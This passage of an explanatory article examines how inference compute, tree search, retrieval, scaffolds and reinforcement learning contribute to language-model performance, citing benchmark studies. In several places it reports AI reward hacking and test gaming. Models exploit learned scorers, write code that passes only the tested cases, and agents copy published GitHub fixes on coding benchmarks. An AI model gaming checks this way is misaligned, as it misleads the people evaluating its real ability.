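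They also asked whether a small model with extra inference compute could replace a model 14 times larger. The answer depends on how much the model will be used. Say that pretraining the small model costs $X$ and answering all its users' questions once costs $Y$. The larger model costs $14X+14Y$. For the same total, the small model can spend $m$ times as much on each answer, where

$$X+mY=14X+14Y,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=14+13\,\frac{X}{Y}.$$

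The compute budget allows the small model 144 times as much computation per answer if $Y$ is a tenth of $X$, but only about 15 times as much if $Y$ is ten times $X$. With light use, the small model often did better than the large one. With heavy use, it kept its advantage on easy questions, but the large model did better on hard ones. A popular chatbot is probably closer to the heavy-use case.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. A separate scorer guided the small model by rating its individual steps, so the whole system had more than 1 billion parameters. The best method again depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

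Both studies show that search can replace a good deal of model size on problems a model already solves sometimes. But models since GPT-4 also solve many problems that earlier models almost never solved, and in Snell's experiments search helped least with such problems.

In the same study, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to revise its own answers, because prompting alone did not get even strong models of the time to do this well. Generating revisions one after another slightly outperformed sampling the same number of answers independently, although the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. The researchers expected later models to learn such skills in ordinary training.

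### o3's low- and high-compute runs on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one and, at later prices, cost about $4,560 per task instead of $26.

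People have cited these runs as evidence for search, and ARC Prize speculated that o3 might be searching through possible chains of thought, perhaps in a way similar to the tree search in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The published token counts support the more modest conclusion that the extra computation went into more samples of the same length. The small run used 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks and the large one 5.7 billion, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. The samples must have run largely in parallel, since the time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes.

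Increasing the number of samples from six to 1,024 raised o3's score by about 12 points. With six samples, o3 already scored 75.7%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Mass sampling can therefore explain only a small part of o3's lead, unless each 56,000-token sample contained a hidden search. Training on the puzzles may explain another part, because OpenAI had included 75% of the benchmark's public training set in o3's training data. ARC Prize did not get to test a version trained without that data.

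The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It was a different model from the preview: it used less inference compute, had no direct training on the puzzles, and was tuned for use in products. Any of these changes could have caused the drop from the preview's score, so the drop doesn't show how much the extra sampling helped.

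### Reasoning models that work without tree search

OpenAI has described o1 as a single model that writes one long text. According to Tibor Blaho's summary of a public question session in September 2024, the o1 team said o1 was "not a 'system'" but a model trained to generate long chains of thought.

OpenAI staff gave more of the history in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had worked for about two years on getting models to solve mathematics, and his colleagues had built several special-purpose systems for it. An early model on the way to o1 beat them all. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to try another path. Lightman had not expected this from a model that predicts one token at a time. Brown said the team had long discussed how to produce this behaviour, then tried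 letting the model think for longer, at least as a baseline. He said backtracking and self-correction appeared "almost emergently". He described Monte Carlo tree search as a form of reasoning that worked well for Go but not for poker, whereas o1's way of thinking longer worked across many subjects.

Some outsiders doubted this account at first. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter on AI research, said o1 might use several models when answering, even though OpenAI had said it was not a system. Lambert later changed his mind and argued in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with no tree and no reward for individual steps, could explain everything OpenAI had shown. One piece of evidence for search had been a chart in which o1's accuracy rose steadily with inference compute, as if someone were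 setting the amount of compute directly. Lambert pointed out that a developer could make the same chart by sampling many answers, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy.

This was an inference from public material, and the staff's statements also leave a gap because they cover only how o1 answers questions. They don't rule out that OpenAI used tree search during training to find good solutions, then taught the model to write them out as single chains.

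DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provided better evidence by publishing its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the company trained without tree search. The company had tried both tree search and step-level reward models and given up on them. The step-level reward models failed partly because individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. The model can also exploit a learned scorer's errors, as in Snell's experiments, and developers then have to keep retraining the scorer.

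DeepSeek's tree search had too many possible texts to explore. A chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second network to judge partial answers, and that network was hard to train. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, notes that this difficulty kept the model from repeatedly improving itself through search, which is how AlphaZero learned.

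DeepSeek's success without either method matters more than its failure to make them work, since another team might have done better with them. R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 US mathematics competition on its first try. DeepSeek also notes that R1 has an advantage over voting and tree search because it adjusts the length of its output to the problem, using fewer tokens on easy ones. A model could therefore reach o1's level without tree search, even if OpenAI did use some form of it.

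Researchers still use tree search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds a search tree during reinforcement learning and trains the model on solutions from the tree. It chooses where to continue by comparing every endpoint in the tree that could still be extended, instead of working down from the root as the standard procedure does.

### When a better model replaces the search procedure

OpenAI's systems for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, came to rely less on search and more on training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for the contest, with the later o3. For o1-ioi, engineers generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and built an elaborate procedure to group them and choose which to submit. For o3, they generated 1,000 programs per whole problem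 and used a much simpler selection method. On the 2024 problems, o3 outscored o1-ioi and passed the gold-medal threshold within the contest's limit of 50 submissions.

During training, o3 learned to do part of what engineers had previously built by hand. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and use its output to check a faster one. This is good evidence that training can replace a hand-made search procedure, but not that it can replace sampling, because OpenAI still drew 1,000 programs for each problem.

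Repeated sampling can still lift a weaker model to a result it could not otherwise reach. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. Their software generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and took turns submitting from them. By September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) had combined a similar approach with specialised training. Its models were first fine-tuned on synthetic solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning on programs that a computer could run and check. At answer time they also refined their programs over several rounds, so a gold medal from such a system reflects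 both the training and the extra computation.

### Formal proofs, program search and parallel modes

Search is most clearly useful where a computer can check every candidate answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software verifies each step. It combines a language model with tree search and reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaZero. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker removes the problem that hurt Snell's beam search, because an invalid proof cannot score well by looking convincing.

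A year later, a version of Google's Gemini with a mode called Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the same contest, writing its proofs in ordinary language. This suggests that general models had caught up with a specialised search system on such problems. But Google describes Deep Think as exploring many ideas in parallel and combining them before it answers, so it did not rely on a single chain of reasoning either.

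Evolutionary program search works like AlphaProof, but on programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for new proposals. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method derived from work from 1969. Such systems can make discoveries that a single answer from the same model would almost certainly miss. However, they need a score that a machine can calculate, and they don't make the underlying model better at ordinary conversation or judging an argument.

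When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a general-purpose product, in August 2025, it said that the Pro version used parallel inference compute. Neither that announcement nor Google's description of Deep Think gave the number of parallel attempts or explained in detail how the product arrives at a final answer. It might take a vote among the attempts, pick one with a learned scorer, or have the model read its own drafts and write a new one. Outsiders can compare a Pro mode with the ordinary version of a model, but they can't tell which of these methods produces the difference.

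Parallel sampling can save time even when it uses more tokens. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A longer single chain needed fewer tokens than a majority vote to reach the same accuracy. But the chains in a vote can run at the same time, so the vote could reach that accuracy 1.6 times faster. A company may therefore offer parallel sampling to shorten the wait, even if a longer chain would be as accurate.

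Multi-agent runs, in which several copies of a model work on one job, are harder to classify. If the copies all attempt the same problem and a checker picks the best attempt, the run is repeated sampling with tools. If each copy takes a different part of the job, the gain comes from dividing the work, and the formula for pass@k does not apply. Large runs can mix the two, and a total count of agents or tokens does not show how much of each a run used.

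## Experiments on retrieval, tools and scaffolds

Retrieval, tools and scaffolds, like tree search, leave a model's parameters unchanged, so researchers can test them by running the same model with and without them. The benefit varies widely because it depends on the model.

### How retrieval works

To build an index, retrieval software cuts a collection of documents into passages, and a network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give passages on similar subjects similar lists. When a question comes in, the encoder turns it into a list too, and the software finds the passages with the closest lists and adds their text to the model's input. An older method, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight, and needs no encoder.

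Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a retriever and a language model in one formula. For a question $x$, the retriever gives each of the $k$ closest passages $z$ a probability, and the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k(x)} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. If the model would answer correctly with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second, its overall probability of answering correctly is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training can raise this number by improving how the model uses a passage or by giving more weight to the useful passage. Chatbots usually take the simpler approach of putting all the passages into one input, from which the model writes a single answer.

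Developers can also build retrieval into pretraining. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) describes RETRO, a DeepMind design that fetches related passages while the model learns to predict text and feeds them in through extra attention layers. On some datasets, it matched ordinary models with ten times as many parameters. Of the ways to use retrieval, this has the best claim to being an architectural advance, because it changes the network itself. But with retrieval switched off, RETRO performed about as well as an ordinary model, so its advantage came from the documents rather than from a generally more capable network. A modest part of that advantage came from test text that also appeared in the database.

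In current chatbots and agents, the model can request a search at any point in its output, read the results and then write a better request. This uses the same kind of loop that lets it run commands. Developers now train models to search this way, partly by reinforcement learning, so a score "with search" also measures how well the model has learned to search.

### Looking up facts

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and o1-preview 42.7%. On a sample of 1,000 questions, answers from a third human trainer, who could consult sources, matched the reference answers 94.4% of the time, and about half of the mismatches seem to have come from faults in the questions or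 references.

The difference gives a rough idea of how much retrieval could add on such questions. It overstates the benefit for ordinary questions, because the trainers kept only questions for which at least one of four OpenAI model responses was wrong. But it doesn't capture the benefit for recent events, where a model most needs to look things up, because SimpleQA excludes anything that changed after 2023.

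Reasoning didn't make up for missing knowledge in the smaller models. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of questions correctly and o1-mini, a reasoning model, 8.1%, though o1-mini declined to answer much more often. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later corrected and balanced the benchmark. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got an F-score of 55.6, a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. On the original questions, GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4 and o1-preview 44.8. Closed-book recall therefore seems to have improved by late 2025, but frontier models were still far from knowing all the facts a person could look up.

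Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, provides a more recent comparison. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising the results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, so the tools reduced its errors by a little under a fifth. The setup with tools included web search, code execution and a budget of up to three million tokens, so search alone may account for only part of the gain. Anthropic blocked known pages about the exam and used another model to look for transcripts in which Mythos Preview had found the answers online.

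OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 57.2% on the same exam with tools, about the same as Mythos Preview scored without tools. The two companies' set-ups may differ, but the choice of model apparently mattered at least as much as the tools. OpenAI published no score for Astra without tools, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 57.2% depended on them.

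### BrowseComp and the skill of searching

BrowseComp is OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. A question might describe a person by several obscure facts, none of which is enough on its own to identify them. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that existing versions of ChatGPT failed these questions both with and without browsing. This selection partly explains why models of that time scored low, so their scores are little evidence of how much browsing helped them in general.

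By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models had web search, as GPT-4 did in 2023. To find out what changed, researchers need to test different models with the same search tool.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with 830 of the questions. They replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, including pages that people had checked for the necessary evidence and others that were only superficially relevant. Each search returned the beginnings of five documents. They tried each model with BM25 and with a stronger, embedding-based search tool.

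| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embedding search | Searches per question with embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 9.5% | 24.9% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, did much worse than o3 with the same search tool. But when Chen and colleagues put all the checked evidence into its input, it answered 93.5% correctly, so its main problem was finding the documents. That takes many rounds of reading results, drawing a conclusion and deciding what to look for next.

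The table shows an interaction between model and retrieval, meaning that the benefit of improving one depends on the other. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with BM25 and 35 with embedding search. When the input already contained all the evidence, a better model could have added at most 6.5 points. Switching from BM25 to embedding search added 21 points for GPT-4.1, 14 for GPT-5 and 7 for Qwen3-32B. Retrieval's contribution therefore has no single value, and the total gain can't be divided into a retrieval share and a model share.

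The two gpt-oss rows give even cleaner evidence, because they have the same parameters and search tool and differ only in reasoning effort. With embedding search, the higher setting added 18 points and raised the number of searches from about two to eighteen. Some of the apparent gain from retrieval therefore came from inference compute, which the model used for searching.

Chen and colleagues also tested adding a tool for opening whole documents. GPT-4.1 gained eight points and Qwen3-32B about one, probably because Qwen3-32B rarely used it. Search-R1, an open model the same size as Qwen3-32B, had special training for search but also scored only 10.4% with embedding search.

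Chen and colleagues used o3 to help look for support for the known answers, and dropped questions for which neither o3 nor human annotators could find enough evidence. This may have favoured o3 and similar models, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between o3 and GPT-4.1, and it can't explain the effect of reasoning effort within gpt-oss.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

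A scaffold can make a larger difference than a search tool. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with human testers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

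The harnesses differ in how much the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. OpenAI had tested these settings on GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the same game again.

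The two headline scores for Astra also come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At high effort, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. Comparing scores at equal effort is fairer, and the gap is still between 36 and 45 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper, costing $17,332 instead of $26,098 at maximum effort.

With the Standard harness, more private reasoning didn't always help. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. Without private reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

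This is good evidence that Astra could do much more than it showed with the Standard harness. OpenAI says the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, so the adapter probably didn't supply solutions or hints about the games. It mostly let the model keep using what it had already worked out. But the result doesn't show that better scaffolding caused the progress between models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the official tests, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. Astra continued this rise, scoring 62.7% without the adapter.

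The adapter's settings also worked much better for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test on the public games, the settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, which was still far from solving the benchmark. Astra's results come from a different set of games, so the gains are not exactly comparable.

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, with a footnote about the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A comparison of the models should use 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard settings as a fair way to compare providers. OpenAI argued that a test should use the same settings as OpenAI's products. Both approaches are reasonable for different purposes, and ARC Prize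 now publishes both kinds of result.

A harness can also contain much of the solution. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness from April 2026 into which ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games. That score reflects the work of the people who built the harness more than the ability of any model, so high scores achieved with scaffolds are not always comparable.

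### Coding agents: changing the scaffold or the model

Coding agents allow a more direct comparison, because several companies and research groups make scaffolds that work with many models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, provide special tools for files and automatically shorten long histories. The third, mini-SWE-agent, is much simpler and provides only a command line.

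For four of the models, the table shows how many of the 45 hardest problems each solved in one run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

In each scaffold, the strongest of these models solved at least 22 more problems than the weakest, while any one model's best and worst runs, whatever the scaffold, differed by at most seven. HY4-Preview solved 24 problems with each of the three scaffolds in its second runs, although its first runs seemed to show a clear advantage for mini-SWE-agent. Changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of about 13% of the problems, the same as running the test again without changing it.

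Some differences did hold up. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs. On a larger set of easier problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue responses that had reached the length limit. No scaffold was consistently best. Earlier, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) had found that the same model's score varied by up to eight points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens it used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

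*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 harder coding tasks. The choice of model explained 2.65% of the variation in success, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.29%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and between runs. The model's share is small partly because all three models solved most of the tasks, so the ratio of the two shares is more informative than either alone. Success rates differed between scaffolds by less than two points for two of the models, but by 7.5 points for the weakest, Inkling.

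These ratios depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. A badly connected scaffold can greatly lower a score. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The comparisons show that switching between competent scaffolds makes little difference on average, but not that a model could do the work without one.

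A scaffold matters most when it removes a specific obstacle. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a coding model to 20,480 tokens of input. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. As with Astra, the scaffold helped by managing which parts of the model's earlier work stayed in its input.

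More elaborate scaffolds can also make a model perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding tasks, using mini-SWE-agent and three other harnesses. Compared with mini-SWE-agent, none of the other three reliably raised a model's score, and in five of the twelve comparisons they clearly lowered it. *SciWorkBench* (2026) similarly found that the same harness helped some models and hurt others on scientific work.

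Scaffolds may have mattered more for earlier models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of tasks with mini-SWE-agent, the simplest scaffold, and 63.7% with its developer's own scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2% and 76.2%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 78.8% with mini-SWE-agent. The scores come from different sources and other settings may also have differed, but most of the gain between these models appears even with mini-SWE-agent.

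Improvements to a scaffold can be hard to detect. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model but nearly doubled token use. They also cite models that were trained on transcripts from a particular harness and scored up to 29 points lower outside it. Developers can therefore improve a model for a particular scaffold, and testing the finished product with and without that scaffold will not show how much of the benefit came from the training.

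### Which gains can't come from retrieval

Web access can also raise a model's coding score without improving its programming. While working on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to have solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Liu and Han had to discard early runs because agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts.

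Current models can solve these problems without the web. In the final version of SWE-Bench Pro V2, agents could contact only the model itself while they worked, and Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the tasks. Live retrieval can't explain that score. The model may have seen some of the fixes during training, since the public code is older than the model, but that would be an effect of training data, not of a search tool.

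Retrieval mainly supplies missing or recent facts, though it can also help with research mathematics, for instance by finding a theorem that a proof needs. It can't help on a closed-book test, where the model has no documents to consult. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved most of its competition problems under these conditions, by writing out its reasoning. Gains on such tests must come from the model's training or from the computation it uses for each answer.

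## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems without documents, tools or tree search, from a reward that a simple program could calculate. The program checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a specified place, or ran the model's code on tests. The model also earned an equally weighted format reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.

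DeepSeek encountered the weakness of RLHF's learned reward models when it trained R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a learned reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model got worse at contest programming. The company therefore used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone. DeepSeek didn't compare the two kinds of reward on the same model and questions, so these numbers give only a rough idea of how much longer training can run on rule-based rewards than on learned ones.

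A model can also exploit a check by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning, or by writing a program that works only on the tested cases. For some of its programming data, DeepSeek had a model generate many tests, then kept only those that correct programs passed and some faulty programs failed.

### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group:

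$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

The training procedure next calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of the tokens in these eight answers. It then adjusts all the parameters at once to make the tokens of the correct answers slightly more likely and those of the wrong answers slightly less likely. The size of each answer's advantage determines how strongly that answer influences the adjustment. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, the adjustment can also affect its answers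 to other problems.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in useless detours. Over many questions, training can still reinforce useful habits without identifying the step that made an answer correct. Suppose the model double-checked its arithmetic in both correct answers and in two of the six wrong ones. Ignoring differences in length and position, the net push towards double-checking is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3. If it had double-checked in one correct answer and three wrong ones, the pushes would cancel out.

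For a group in which a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A single correct answer among eight therefore gets a stronger push, +2.65. But if all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers need problems the model solves some of the time, and have to find harder ones as it improves.

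The full objective adds two limits on how far the model can move:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $\rho_i$ is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since the model wrote it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, training stops reinforcing a correct answer once it has become 20% more likely. The last term is the same penalty for drifting from a reference model as in RLHF, but it matters much less here because a program that compares two numbers works equally well however strange the reasoning looks. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and regularly replaced the reference with the latest model. *The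 Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) left the penalty out.

Before GRPO, developers commonly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward an unfinished answer will get. That network is usually about as large as the language model, and the prediction is hard when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this is why GRPO often samples far more answers per question than RLHF does.

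### R1-Zero and other models built on the same base

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it a template that asked for reasoning followed by an answer, but no worked solutions. At each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised the final score to 86.7%. On the MATH benchmark, the model soon solved at least 90% of the problems on the three easier levels. On the hardest level, it improved from about 55% to 90% during training.

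The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 steps. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. Some of the improvement therefore came from more inference compute, which the model had learned to use during training. This makes the effects of training and inference compute hard to separate, though the philosopher Toby Ord has tried to do so for released models.

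DeepSeek also built an ordinary chat model, V3, on the same base, which allows a fairly direct comparison of different kinds of post-training.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
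| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference ratings) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero did much better than V3 in mathematics and science, but much worse at following instructions and in preference ratings. On IF-Eval, it scored even lower than the base model, which got 58.6%. Checkable rewards had mostly improved performance on the kinds of tasks they covered. R1 recovered the other skills through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, some of which used preference rewards.

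The rise from 15.6% somewhat overstates the effect of what was special about R1-Zero's training. V3 reached 39.2% with more conventional post-training, so part of R1-Zero's gain may have come from skills that conventional training also teaches, such as presenting a final answer properly. The base model was also well prepared by its pretraining data, which DeepSeek says contained a great deal of mathematics and code and many web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models.

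The reinforcement learning took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. The resulting model scored twice as high on AIME as V3, which was trained from the same base.

### Passing the skill on to smaller models

DeepSeek then used data from R1's training pipeline to train smaller models, a process called distillation. It sampled many answers to each reasoning problem from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It added other material to make a set of about 800,000 examples, then used the set to fine-tune six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on these models, but they reasoned better than the standard instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

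Once a large model has produced good chains of thought, a smaller one can learn from them by ordinary next-token training. This makes it harder to trace where an ability came from. A developer can truthfully say it trained a model without reinforcement learning, even if the model's reasoning skill depends on another model's reinforcement learning.

### Scaling up from o1 to o3 and Composer 1.5

Alongside its chart of o1's accuracy against inference compute, OpenAI published a chart showing that accuracy on AIME rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning. Both charts used a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further gain of the same size took several times as much compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders can't tell how much compute it used.

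OpenAI reportedly used ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took this figure from a graph that appeared briefly in OpenAI's video introducing o3. Khatri and colleagues also cite OpenAI for an increase of more than tenfold. Redwood guessed that o3's base model was only slightly better than o1's and that most of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning. If the base models were that similar, o3's improvement is strong evidence for the value of the extra training, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed which base model it used.

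*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Post-training used more compute than pretraining. Composer 1.5 quickly passed Composer 1 on Cursor's internal coding benchmark and kept improving with further training, with the largest gains on difficult tasks.

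Both versions share a pretrained model, so better pretraining can't explain the difference between them. However, Cursor also trained Composer 1.5 to adjust its thinking to the difficulty of a task and to summarise its work when it ran out of input space. These changes may account for part of the improvement. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check how large the gain was.

### How returns to reinforcement learning scale

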